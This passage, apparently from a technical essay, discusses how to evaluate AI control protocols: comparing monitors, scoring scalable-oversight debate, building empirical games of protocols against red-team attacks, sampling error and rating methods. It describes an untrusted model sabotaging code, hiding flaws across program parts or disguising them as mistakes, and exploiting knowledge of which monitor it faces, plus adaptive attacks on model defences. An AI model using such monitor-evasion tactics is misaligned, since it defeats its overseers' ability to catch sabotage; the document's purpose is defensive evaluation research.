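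"At least as good" can mean no better in a particular case. The lecture notes compare one reading from a test that is right three-quarters of the time with two independent readings. Two readings are more informative, since anyone who has both can ignore the second. But the second reading doesn't help a person who starts at 50:50 and only wants to guess correctly. If the readings agree, the person makes the same guess as after the first, and if they disagree, the person can do no better than a coin toss. The success rate is 75% with one reading or two.

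Neither of the company's monitors is a degraded copy of the other. Suppose that somebody tries to imitate B using only A's reports, raising a flag with probability x when A flags and y when A doesn't. To match B on harmful and harmless actions, they need

0.95x + 0.05y = 0.80 and 0.10x + 0.90y = 0.01.

Keeping false alarms down to 1% limits x to at most 0.1 and y to at most about 0.011. The imitation would then catch less than 10% of harmful actions, far short of B's 80%. Imitating A from B's reports also fails. The equations are 0.80x + 0.20y = 0.95 for harmful actions caught and 0.01x + 0.99y = 0.10 for false alarms. The second equation limits y to at most about 0.10, so the imitation catches at most 82% of harmful actions, short of A's 95%.

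*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives a quicker test for sources with two possible reports. The test is to start with a 50% belief that an action is harmful and see where each report moves it.

| | Belief after a flag | Belief after no flag |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Monitor A | 90% | 5% |
| Monitor B | 99% | 17% |

One monitor is better for everyone only if the probability of harm is at least as high when it flags an action and at least as low when it doesn't. The probability is higher after a flag from B than after one from A, but it is lower when A doesn't flag than when B doesn't, so the two can't be ranked without knowing the payoffs. A monitor C that copied A but discarded a fifth of its flags at random would catch 76% of harmful actions with 8% false alarms. The probability of harm would be 90% with a flag from C and 21% without one. Both figures lie within the range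 of A and of B, so nobody with access to either would have any reason to use C.

If a monitor has an adjustable threshold, the comparison should cover its whole ROC curve, which shows the catch rate at each false-alarm rate. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that if one monitor's curve lies above another's everywhere, every decision-maker prefers it, whatever their losses and chosen threshold. A and B could be the same monitor at two thresholds, so two research teams that appear to disagree about monitors may only have chosen different thresholds.

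Most pairs of sources can't be ranked in this way, and having more than two kinds of action makes it harder. In an example adapted from Blackwell, one monitor never flags harmless actions, flags half of those that do reversible harm and flags all those that do irreversible harm. A second monitor flags the same three kinds of action 49%, 50% and 52% of the time. The second monitor is nearly useless, but it isn't a degraded copy of the first, because adding noise to the first monitor's reports always produces evenly spaced rates. The second monitor is therefore slightly better for some set of payoffs. Probably no overseer has those payoffs, so two protocols that Blackwell's test can't rank can still be easy to choose between in practice.

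Blackwell's theorem is about a single decision-maker, but in games, extra information can hurt. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes two players who guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player guesses the opposite colour and each makes $3 on average. When both have seen it, both guess correctly and each gets only $2.

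This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where giving a player more information never lowers the payoff that player can guarantee. When each side gets its own separate evidence, a change in information is certain to help a player in every game only if that player's information gets no worse and the opponent's gets no better. Replacing monitor C with A can't lower the value of the game for a blue team unless the untrusted model also gains information, for example by seeing A's scores.

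### When judge accuracy misleads

Research on scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI, has already had to deal with a misleading single score. Researchers test protocols such as debate between two AIs and consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and a judge can question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both with a judge who answers alone. Researchers have usually scored these protocols by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right.

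Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show what is wrong with this score using a deliberately bad protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the judge would be right equally often. OpenTrust would therefore beat most real protocols with a weak judge, even though it contains no oversight and its accuracy comes entirely from the AI's honesty.

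Experimenters have often avoided this by making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate then does better than consultancy, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this form of consultancy a weak baseline, because its judge half the time hears only the wrong side, while a debate judge hears both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which a stronger consultant lowered the judge's accuracy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments with human judges by Michael and colleagues (2023), who found that many errors under consultancy arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

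Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference (ASD) instead, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run each question twice, with the AI arguing for the true answer once and for the false answer once. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p₀ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. Then

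ASD = log p₁ − log p₀.

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0, which is the right score for a protocol that rewards lying as much as honesty.

In their experiment, the researchers avoided infinite scores by replacing the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₀). They used 100 school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o mini was the only judge, and the five AI agents were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The second column in the table estimates how good the judge's beliefs would be if the AI leaned towards whichever answer scored better. Values closer to zero are better.

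| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Judge hears one argument | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |

Debate performed best, and the number of turns made no significant difference. Consultancy did much worse than letting the judge answer alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the back-and-forth makes the judge easier to manipulate. The consultants also had different instructions from the other agents, which could explain part of the gap.

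The experiment is small, and the researchers describe it as a demonstration. For this judge, the gap between consultancy and the other protocols is large enough to take seriously, but debate's lead over the judge alone is much smaller and could change with another judge or harder questions. More persuasive AIs increase the ASD under debate but don't clearly do so under consultancy. With five agents, these trends are at best suggestive. The lies came from models the researchers had told to lie, so the results also depend on how well those models imitate a deceptive AI.

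ASD is also limited as a score for control protocols because it measures an incentive, and a red team may not respond to incentives. Suppose that under another protocol, the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.4 and a lying one with probability 0.3. The logarithmic ASD is again 0.29, but lies and honest work both succeed half as often as under the original protocol. The formula from the experiment gives 0.4 for the original protocol and 0.2 for this one. The two versions of the metric therefore give different answers about whether the protocols are equally good, and neither shows that one is safer and the other more useful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst ASD as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

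### One score or the whole frontier

The best argument for a single score is that an overseer has to choose a protocol, and that choice implies a weighting of safety, usefulness and cost even if nobody states it. A company that picks monitor B at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is acting as if a miss is less bad than 600 reviews. Stating the weighting lets other people object to it. A single payoff also lets evaluators calculate the value of a game and rank protocols consistently, whereas rankings built from many pairwise results can be inconsistent. A frontier also becomes less useful as the number of scores grows, because almost every protocol is then the best at something.

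But the right weights for safety, usefulness and cost differ between overseers. A hospital and a video game studio could use the same monitors and rightly make different choices, and neither can get what it needs from a score calculated with the other's weights. An average can hide as much information as fixed weights do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) finds that ranking AI agents by their worst results gives a different order from ranking them by their average, and recommends reporting both.

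A published frontier covers only the scores that somebody thought to measure. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect the records of their runs, they found agents that had used the wrong credit card to book flights, a mistake that a chart of accuracy against cost would not show.

Games pose an additional problem, because the worst attack depends on how much a flaw counts relative to a review. Suppose that against some protocol, a quiet attack gets 5 flaws through and causes 100 reviews, while a noisy one gets 3 flaws through and causes 900. If a flaw counts as much as 100 reviews, the quiet attack does harm equal to 600 reviews and the noisy one 1,200. If a flaw counts as much as 1,000 reviews, the totals are 5,100 for the quiet attack and 3,900 for the noisy one. A research team that assumed the lower weight would report only the noisy attack, and a reader who used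 the higher weight would then underestimate the protocol's worst case by 1,200 reviews.

It therefore makes sense to solve the game with one payoff and publish the separate counts for every attack the red team tried, including those that weren't the worst under the chosen weights. Readers can then apply their own weights and find the new worst case. The published counts will still omit attacks that the red team never developed because they looked unpromising under the original weights, so a red team should search under several sets of weights from the start.

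## Estimating the game from experiments

Von Stengel could derive the payoffs of his inspection game from its rules. The rules of a control game don't determine how often a monitor will notice a flaw that a given model has hidden in a given program, so researchers have to measure this by running the strategies against each other. A payoff table estimated from such runs is called an empirical game, and building and solving one is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys more than twenty years of this work on auctions, poker, financial markets and cybersecurity, and cites a study that ranks strategies for defending a computer network.

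The procedure is a loop.

1. Choose a few strategies for each side.
2. Run every blue-team strategy against every red-team strategy many times.
3. Average the results for each pair to fill in the payoff table.
4. Solve the table as if it were exact.
5. Look for a strategy outside the table that would do better against the solution.
6. Add that strategy, run the missing pairs and solve the table again. Stop when the search finds nothing better or the money runs out.

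### Three protocols and two attacks

Suppose a company tests three protocols, P, Q and R, with the same audit budget and about the same number of false alarms, so that only the catch rate matters. P examines each part of a program closely, Q examines how the parts fit together, and R does a little of both. The red team has two strategies. Attack 1 hides a flaw inside one part, and Attack 2 splits a flaw across several parts. The table shows how often each protocol catches each attack.

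| Protocol | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average | Worst case |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| P | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Q | 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| R | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

P and Q have the highest average catch rates, while R has the best worst case. A company that had to pick one protocol and wanted the highest guaranteed catch rate would choose R. It can do better by choosing randomly between P and Q for each program and keeping each choice secret. If it uses P with probability p, it catches 90p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 40p percent of Attack 1 and 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p percent of Attack 2. Both rates are 65% at p = 3/8. The red team can hold the company to 65% by using each attack half the time, so 65% is the value of this game.

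The mix's advantage over R depends on the untrusted model not knowing which protocol it faces. If it could find out, it would use Attack 2 against P and Attack 1 against Q, and the mix would catch only about 46%.

### Regret and the search for a better reply

A player's regret is the most it could gain by switching to another strategy while the other side keeps its own. In symbols, if σ is the pair of strategies in use and σ₋ᵢ is the other side's part of it, player i's regret is

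εᵢ(σ) = max over s of uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

If the company uses R and the red team uses each attack half the time, the company catches 60%. It could catch 65% by switching to P, so its regret is 5 percentage points. If the company instead uses P with probability 3/8 and Q with probability 5/8, neither side can gain by switching, so both regrets are zero and the pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the table.

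The equilibrium of the estimated game may not be an equilibrium of the real game. Suppose the red team keeps looking and finds Attack 3, which disguises the flaw as an ordinary mistake. P and Q each catch it 30% of the time, and R catches it 55% of the time. Against the mix of P and Q, the red team can now lower the catch rate from 65% to 30%, so its true regret was 35 points. The company's best choice is R again, this time on its own. Moving any probability from R to P or Q would lower the catch rate against Attack 3, so the most the company can guarantee is 55%.

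Wellman and colleagues point out that the measured regret of a fixed pair of strategies can never fall as the table grows, because each new strategy gives a player another option to switch to. Regret within a table is therefore a lower bound on regret in the real game. For the same reason, the catch rate that a protocol guarantees against the attacks in the table is an upper bound on the rate it guarantees against every attack.

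A round of the loop can leave the company worse off. If it had tested only R, it would have used R and had a true guarantee of 55%. By adding P and Q before anybody had found Attack 3, it moved to a mix with a true guarantee of 30%. Wellman and colleagues describe a four-strategy game in which adding the strategies one at a time produces solutions with true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. In that game, a company that runs out of money after the third round would have done better to stop after the first, but it can't tell this from its own table.

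Checking a solution requires measuring fewer cells than finding one. To confirm that R and Attack 3 are best replies to each other, the company needs to measure only R's row and Attack 3's column, which is five of the nine cells. With 20 strategies on each side, it would need 39 cells out of 400. The reduction is smaller when the solution mixes many strategies.

### Automating the search

Looking for a better reply is the step that needs the most ingenuity. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) automated it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* with a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a strategy, and an oracle here is any procedure that returns a good reply to the other side's current mix of strategies. PSRO finds these replies with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn more reward.

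PSRO starts with one random strategy for each side. In every round, a solver computes a mixed strategy for each side from the current table. The method then trains a new strategy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mix, adds the new strategies to the table, and runs the missing pairs to fill it in. In the company's game, the red team would train a model to hide flaws, facing P three-eighths of the time and Q the rest. If the training worked, the model might learn something like Attack 3. The blue team could train a new monitor in the same way, or just adjust the threshold of an old one.

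PSRO generalises an older method called double oracle, which adds an exact best reply in each round. With two players and finitely many strategies, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, because every round either adds a new strategy or shows that neither side can improve. It may have to add every strategy first, as in rock–paper–scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves.

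Once the solution is R against Attack 3, training a new protocol only against Attack 3 does not reward it for catching Attack 1, so it may become worse at doing so. Lanctot and colleagues call this overfitting to the current equilibrium, and one of their remedies gives every earlier strategy at least a small probability of appearing in training. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, stop the solver before it reaches an exact equilibrium. Their version improved faster than double oracle in simplified poker and four other games, including Go, probably because the inexact solutions tended to have lower regret in the full game. Researchers running a control experiment can apply the same idea by hand if they keep testing new protocols against old attacks, even ones that the current solution never uses.

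Both methods treat a whole protocol as a single row, however many decisions it contains. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes representing the empirical game as a tree of moves instead. A tree would suit protocols in which the right action depends on how many audits are left, but it takes more data to estimate.

### The worst attack found so far

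A trained reply may be weaker than the best possible reply, depending on how well it was trained. The standard measure of a strategy's weakness is how it performs against its worst-case opponent. Nobody can calculate this in a large game, because finding that opponent means going through every possible course of play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an opponent and use its result instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the AI and about 0.25 against later versions. The paper describes such a result as a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more.

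The worst case a red team measures is only the worst it has found so far, so protocols that faced red teams of unequal strength can't be ranked by their measured worst cases. Suppose one research team tests the mix of P and Q with Attacks 1 and 2 and reports a worst case of 65%. Another tests R with all three attacks and reports 55%. The mix looks better by 10 points because it wasn't tested with Attack 3, but its true worst case is no higher than 30%.

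Research on machine-learning security suggests that a strong red team can succeed far more often than a weak one. Much of this work compares fixed attacks, written without the defence in mind, with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors. They warn that their figures don't show which defence is best, because they tested each one using its original paper's procedure.

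The gap isn't always that large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another model the gap was 11.5 points. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence that stopped 94% of fixed attacks still stopped 87% of adaptive ones. The second result comes from researchers testing their own defence, so the small gap may reflect weak attacks as much as a strong defence.

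Adaptive testing lowers some defences' scores more than others, so fixed tests can give the wrong ranking. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences on several models. On one model, the defence that did better on fixed tests let through 57.4% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0%.

The clearest demonstration comes from the board game Go, where the winner is indisputable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but has a weakness that even amateurs can learn to exploit. One version, trained against this weakness, never lost to the adversary that first exposed it. The researchers then retuned the adversary with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games.

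They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve, much as in PSRO. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with, but new adversaries still beat it 81–90% of the time. One of them needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. The defence helped somewhat, since the last adversary's win rate fell to 42% when KataGo could search much longer before each move.

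In this experiment, some intermediate versions of KataGo seemed more robust than the final one, but the researchers think this was because their adversaries got stuck during training. When they trained an adversary starting from an earlier, less specialised one, it found a completely different weakness and won 91% of its games. A red team that always begins with its best existing attack may therefore miss other weaknesses.

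The measured catch rate also depends on the red team's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. In a control protocol the target is the monitor, which is usually weaker than the untrusted model. A red team that relied on a model no stronger than the monitor could therefore report a high catch rate that wouldn't hold against the untrusted model. The attackers in the study were trying to get harmful answers out of a model, not to get sabotage past a monitor, so the size of the effect may be different in a control protocol.

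### Making red teams comparable

One remedy is to pool the attacks, so that every protocol faces every attack that any red team has found. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give a good reason to score methods by a common rule. In one of their examples, two search methods produced exactly the same strategies, but one appeared better because each was scored by its own rule. However, they also found that a solution with high regret in the true game can have low regret in the pooled one.

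In the Go experiments, for example, the defended KataGo would have had a perfect score if the researchers had tested it only with the existing adversary. An attack that a red team developed for P may fail against Q because of a trivial problem that an hour's work would fix. So in addition to the pooled attacks, each protocol needs a new search for attacks by red teams with the same skill, time, computing power and knowledge of the protocol.

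A red team that spends equal effort on each protocol may not search them equally thoroughly, because one protocol's weakness may be harder to find than another's. That difficulty is a real advantage if the untrusted model is no better at searching than the red team was, but the advantage could disappear if the model is much better.

A company can sometimes rank two protocols without finding the best attack on each, because one of them has a guarantee that follows from its rules. For example, secretly auditing three random parts of a ten-part program catches a single-part flaw 30% of the time whatever the red team does, if the auditor is reliable. If a red team finds a single-part flaw that another protocol catches only 20% of the time, that protocol's worst case is at most 20%, which is worse than random audits. Two protocols can't be compared this way if both worst cases were estimated only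 by red teaming, because each estimate is just an upper bound on the true worst-case catch rate.

### Sampling error

Even for a known attack, the catch rate is an estimate. Suppose a protocol stops all 300 attempts in an experiment. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The data therefore rule out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. With n trials and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need around 30,000 trials without a miss.

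The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts are ten runs on each of 30 tasks, and a protocol either always or never catches the flaw in a given task, the experiment amounts to 30 trials and the limit rises to about 10%. Real tasks fall between this extreme and full independence. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated requests 49 times each, the average success rate per try was about 20% for most randomness settings. More randomness raised the chance that a request would succeed at least once, because it spread the successes over more requests. Since an average gives little information about how the failures are distributed, a research team should report the results for each task separately.

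Sampling error is a bigger problem for a whole table. With 100 runs per cell, an estimate of 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way, which is twice the gap between R's guarantee and the value of the first game. There are also more chances to be wrong. If each of nine cells has a separate 95% interval, all nine intervals are correct only 63% of the time. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, address this by requiring every cell to be accurate at once. For a table of k catch rates, a standard bound says that

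m = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

runs per cell are enough to get every cell within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For nine cells, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, that is about 1,180 runs per cell, or 10,600 in total. A margin of 1 point would take 25 times as many.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that if every cell is within ε of the truth, any equilibrium of the estimated table has a regret of at most 2ε in the true one. The bound is 2ε because the current strategy may look ε better than it is and the best alternative ε worse. If ε is 5 points, the company could still gain up to 10 points by switching. The bound covers only the strategies in the table, so it gives no protection against Attack 3.

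These bounds are cautious. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, 20 runs per cell gave a guaranteed margin of 5.63, but the solution's true regret was only 0.01. They describe a less conservative method called bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing data, builds a new table each time and measures how much the regret varies. In the same example, it gave an average regret of 0.24. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can be too optimistic when the data are skewed, and data on rare sabotage are extremely skewed. If the company resamples 300 trials without a miss, every new sample will also have no misses, so the estimated uncertainty will be zero.

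Noise also makes a protocol look worse when the red team tries more attacks. Suppose R catches each of ten attacks exactly 60% of the time, and the red team runs each attack 100 times. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 52% just by chance, whereas the measured rate for a single attack would average 60%. The red team can correct for this by taking the attack that R caught least often, running it again on new tasks, and reporting the second result.

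Researchers can reduce the number of runs by no longer sampling pairs that are very unlikely to affect the solution, or by adjusting for luck. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain game in which each run took seven hours of computer time and the results depended heavily on how much the simulated customers happened to buy. Adjusting for this demand cut the simulation needed by up to half. In a control experiment, researchers could adjust for the difficulty of the programming tasks in the same way.

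### Sabotage on request

More runs don't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be meaningless however many patients took part. In a control experiment, the main worry of this kind is that the sabotage is simulated. The red team writes the flaws itself, or instructs or trains a model to write them, so nobody observes a model sabotaging a company for reasons of its own.

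In a worst-case analysis, the red team doesn't have to predict how a hostile model would behave, as long as it includes an attack at least as damaging. A successful simulated attack is also informative by itself, because if a model that is following instructions can get a flaw past the protocol, another model with the same abilities and information could do so too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many red-team exercises aim only to prove that a failure can happen, without estimating a rate.

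A simulated attack that fails is much weaker evidence. A model may be bad at sabotage on request because its training taught it to avoid such behaviour. People who plant flaws by hand may have a recognisable style, and a monitor that catches 90% of their flaws might be detecting the style. One check is to have several red teams create flaws independently and compare the monitor's catch rates across teams. This would expose a monitor that had learned one team's habits, but not one that relied on something all the teams share.

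The test environment can also be misleading. Wellman and colleagues stress that a simulator is a model of the real game and may leave things out. Small, tidy test programs give the red team fewer places to hide a flaw than a company's real code would, and they probably make the auditor's job easier.

Simulation can't show how often a model would misbehave. R misses 45% of Attack 3 attempts, so the expected number of flaws that get through is 0.45 times the number of attempts. The table doesn't estimate that number, and neither does any other result from a red team that was asked to attack. An overseer can calculate a guarantee from the table, but has to assume a rate of sabotage to calculate expected harm.

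False alarms, review time and the quality of the finished work are easier to measure, because the company can observe them while the untrusted model does its ordinary job. But nobody knows for certain that the ordinary work is harmless, so some apparent false alarms could be sabotage that the reviewer failed to recognise. Careful audits of a random sample would show whether this is common, within the same sampling limits as before.

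If an overseer ever catches a model in real sabotage, the overseer can add the attack to the table and run it against every protocol. If the protocols catch it less often than any attack already in the table, the red team missed something important. A higher catch rate would be only mildly reassuring, because the attacks an overseer catches are probably easier to catch than the ones it misses.

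## Ranking protocols from a table of results

Most readers of a table of catch rates will want to know which protocol won. The earlier table has no obvious winner because P is best against Attack 1, Q is best against Attack 2, and R has the best worst case. A rating system will still rank them, but how reliable the ranking is depends on how well the system's assumptions fit the table.

### Elo ratings and cycles

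The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of games, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Many public leaderboards for chatbots use the Bradley–Terry model, which fits the same kind of formula to all the games at once.

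The formula implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A has to beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, turn this into an exact condition. Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates if and only if

log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0

for every three players i, j and k. In other words, the log-odds have to cancel out around every loop of three. Rock–paper–scissors fails this test badly. If each move beat its victim 90% of the time, the sum would be 3 × log 9. Elo would give all three moves the same rating and predict 50% for every game.

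Cycles also occur among real players. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs (seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen), and three of the programs form a cycle.

| | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
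| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The researchers then gave each program two extra numbers to capture cyclic strengths and weaknesses, which changed the predictions to 72%, 98% and 55%. But with three numbers each, the programs no longer have a single ranking.

A table can have a consistent order and still break the condition that odds multiply. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds would give A only a 57% chance against C. Fitted Elo ratings put the three in the right order but give A about a 78% chance against C instead of 90%.

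Control protocols don't play each other, but Elo ratings can be computed by counting each catch as a protocol's win over an attack. The ratings then fit only if the ratio between two protocols' odds of a catch is the same against every attack. Against Attack 1, P's odds are 9 to 1 and Q's are even, a ratio of 9. Against Attack 2, P's odds are 2 to 3 and Q's are 4 to 1, a ratio of 1/6, so no pair of ratings can fit both results.

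### Copies that change the order

Averages and Elo ratings also depend on how often the same thing appears in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents that average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which moves the third agent from last place to first.

Adding copies of an opponent has the same effect on Elo ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Their ratings are equal. If a second copy of C joins, B has another opponent it usually beats and A has another it usually loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that B's rating rises to 63 and A's falls to −63. These ratings imply that B should beat A about two times in three, although B loses 90% of those games. Using data from a real chatbot leaderboard, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026)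 found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that copies of one model could move a different model up by as many as 15 places.

These distortions can also affect what people build. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever model got the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skills over-represented in the test prompts. A control experiment runs the same risk if its red team writes ten variants of Attack 1 because they are easy to produce. P's average catch rate would rise from 65% to 85%, Q's would fall from 65% to 53%, and developers would have a reason to copy P.

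### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is to play a second game on the results. One player picks from the agents, the other picks from the tasks, and the payoffs are the scores in the table. The equilibrium of this game gives the weights for what they call the Nash average. For a table of protocols and attacks, the second game again has the blue team play against the red team.

With Attacks 1 and 2, the red team's equilibrium uses each attack half the time. If someone adds an exact copy of Attack 1, the red team gains nothing and still uses Attack 2 half the time. It can split the other half between Attack 1 and the copy in any way, so there are now many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which means the most even probabilities. Here, that gives Attack 1 and its copy 25% each.

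| Protocol | Plain average | Plain average with the copy | Nash average, with or without the copy |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| P | 65% | 73% | 65% |
| Q | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| R | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The copy breaks the tie between P and Q in the plain average but does not change the Nash average. Nash averaging also works for players who face each other. In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each player a third of the weight. When a second C is added, the two copies share C's third, and every player's rating stays at zero.

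Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, because other games can have many separate equilibria that give different ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players. Its method finds the most stable joint plan, the one players would lose most by deviating from, and rates each strategy by what its player would gain by switching to it, which is at most zero. As with Nash averaging, adding copies of a strategy doesn't change the ratings. An evaluator would need something like this if the auditor had its own incentives and counted as a third player.

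### Weights that ignore most of the tasks

The main criticism of Nash averaging comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Lanctot and colleagues applied the method to eight game-playing agents with scores on 54 Atari games. The equilibrium put all its weight on four of the games, and four agents tied for first place. When the researchers added a human player and an agent that pressed buttons at random, the weight moved to another four games, only one of which was in the original set, and the tie changed too. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, the equilibrium put weight on only two tasks, with 86.5% on online shopping. This was the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 ended up level with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

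The same thing happens to the protocols when the red team finds Attack 3. All the weight goes to that attack, so the Nash averages of P, Q and R are their catch rates against it (30%, 30% and 55%).

This is less of a flaw for control protocols than for Atari, because a red team chooses its attack to defeat the protocol, while nobody chooses Atari games to make an agent fail. An overseer who wants a guarantee should care most about the attack that works best.

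A more serious problem is that the weights can jump after a small change in the data, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose R's catch rate against Attack 3 were 61% instead of 55%, a difference within the margin of error for 100 runs. The weight on Attack 3 would fall from 100% to 14%, and P, Q and R would all have a Nash average of 60.1%, erasing R's 25-point lead. Yet the blue team's best mix would hardly change, since it would still use R 97% of the time. All the protocols in an equilibrium mix get equal ratings, whatever their share of the mix. A research team that publishes Nash averages should therefore also publish the mix and the value of the game.

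### Letting the tasks vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. An agent is a Condorcet winner if, compared with each other agent in turn, it wins on more tasks than it loses. On the Atari data, all nine voting methods they tried put the same agent first.

They favour the maximal lottery. For each pair of agents, it subtracts the number of voters who prefer the second from the number who prefer the first. It then solves the resulting table as a zero-sum game, and each agent's equilibrium probability is its share of the win. Of the nine methods, only this one has all three properties they consider most relevant. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the others, and if two groups of voters agree on a winner, merging the groups doesn't change the result.

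Among P, Q and R, R wins the vote across the three attacks, beating each of the others by two votes to one. But adding two copies of Attack 1 would make P the winner, with three votes to R's two, even though P misses 70% of Attack 3. Maximal lotteries protect against copies of a protocol but not against copies of an attack. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they want evaluators to be able to give some tasks more weight than others. Voting also ignores the size of each difference, so catching 1% more of an attack counts as much as catching 40% more. This makes voting a poor way to combine attacks if the aim is to limit harm.

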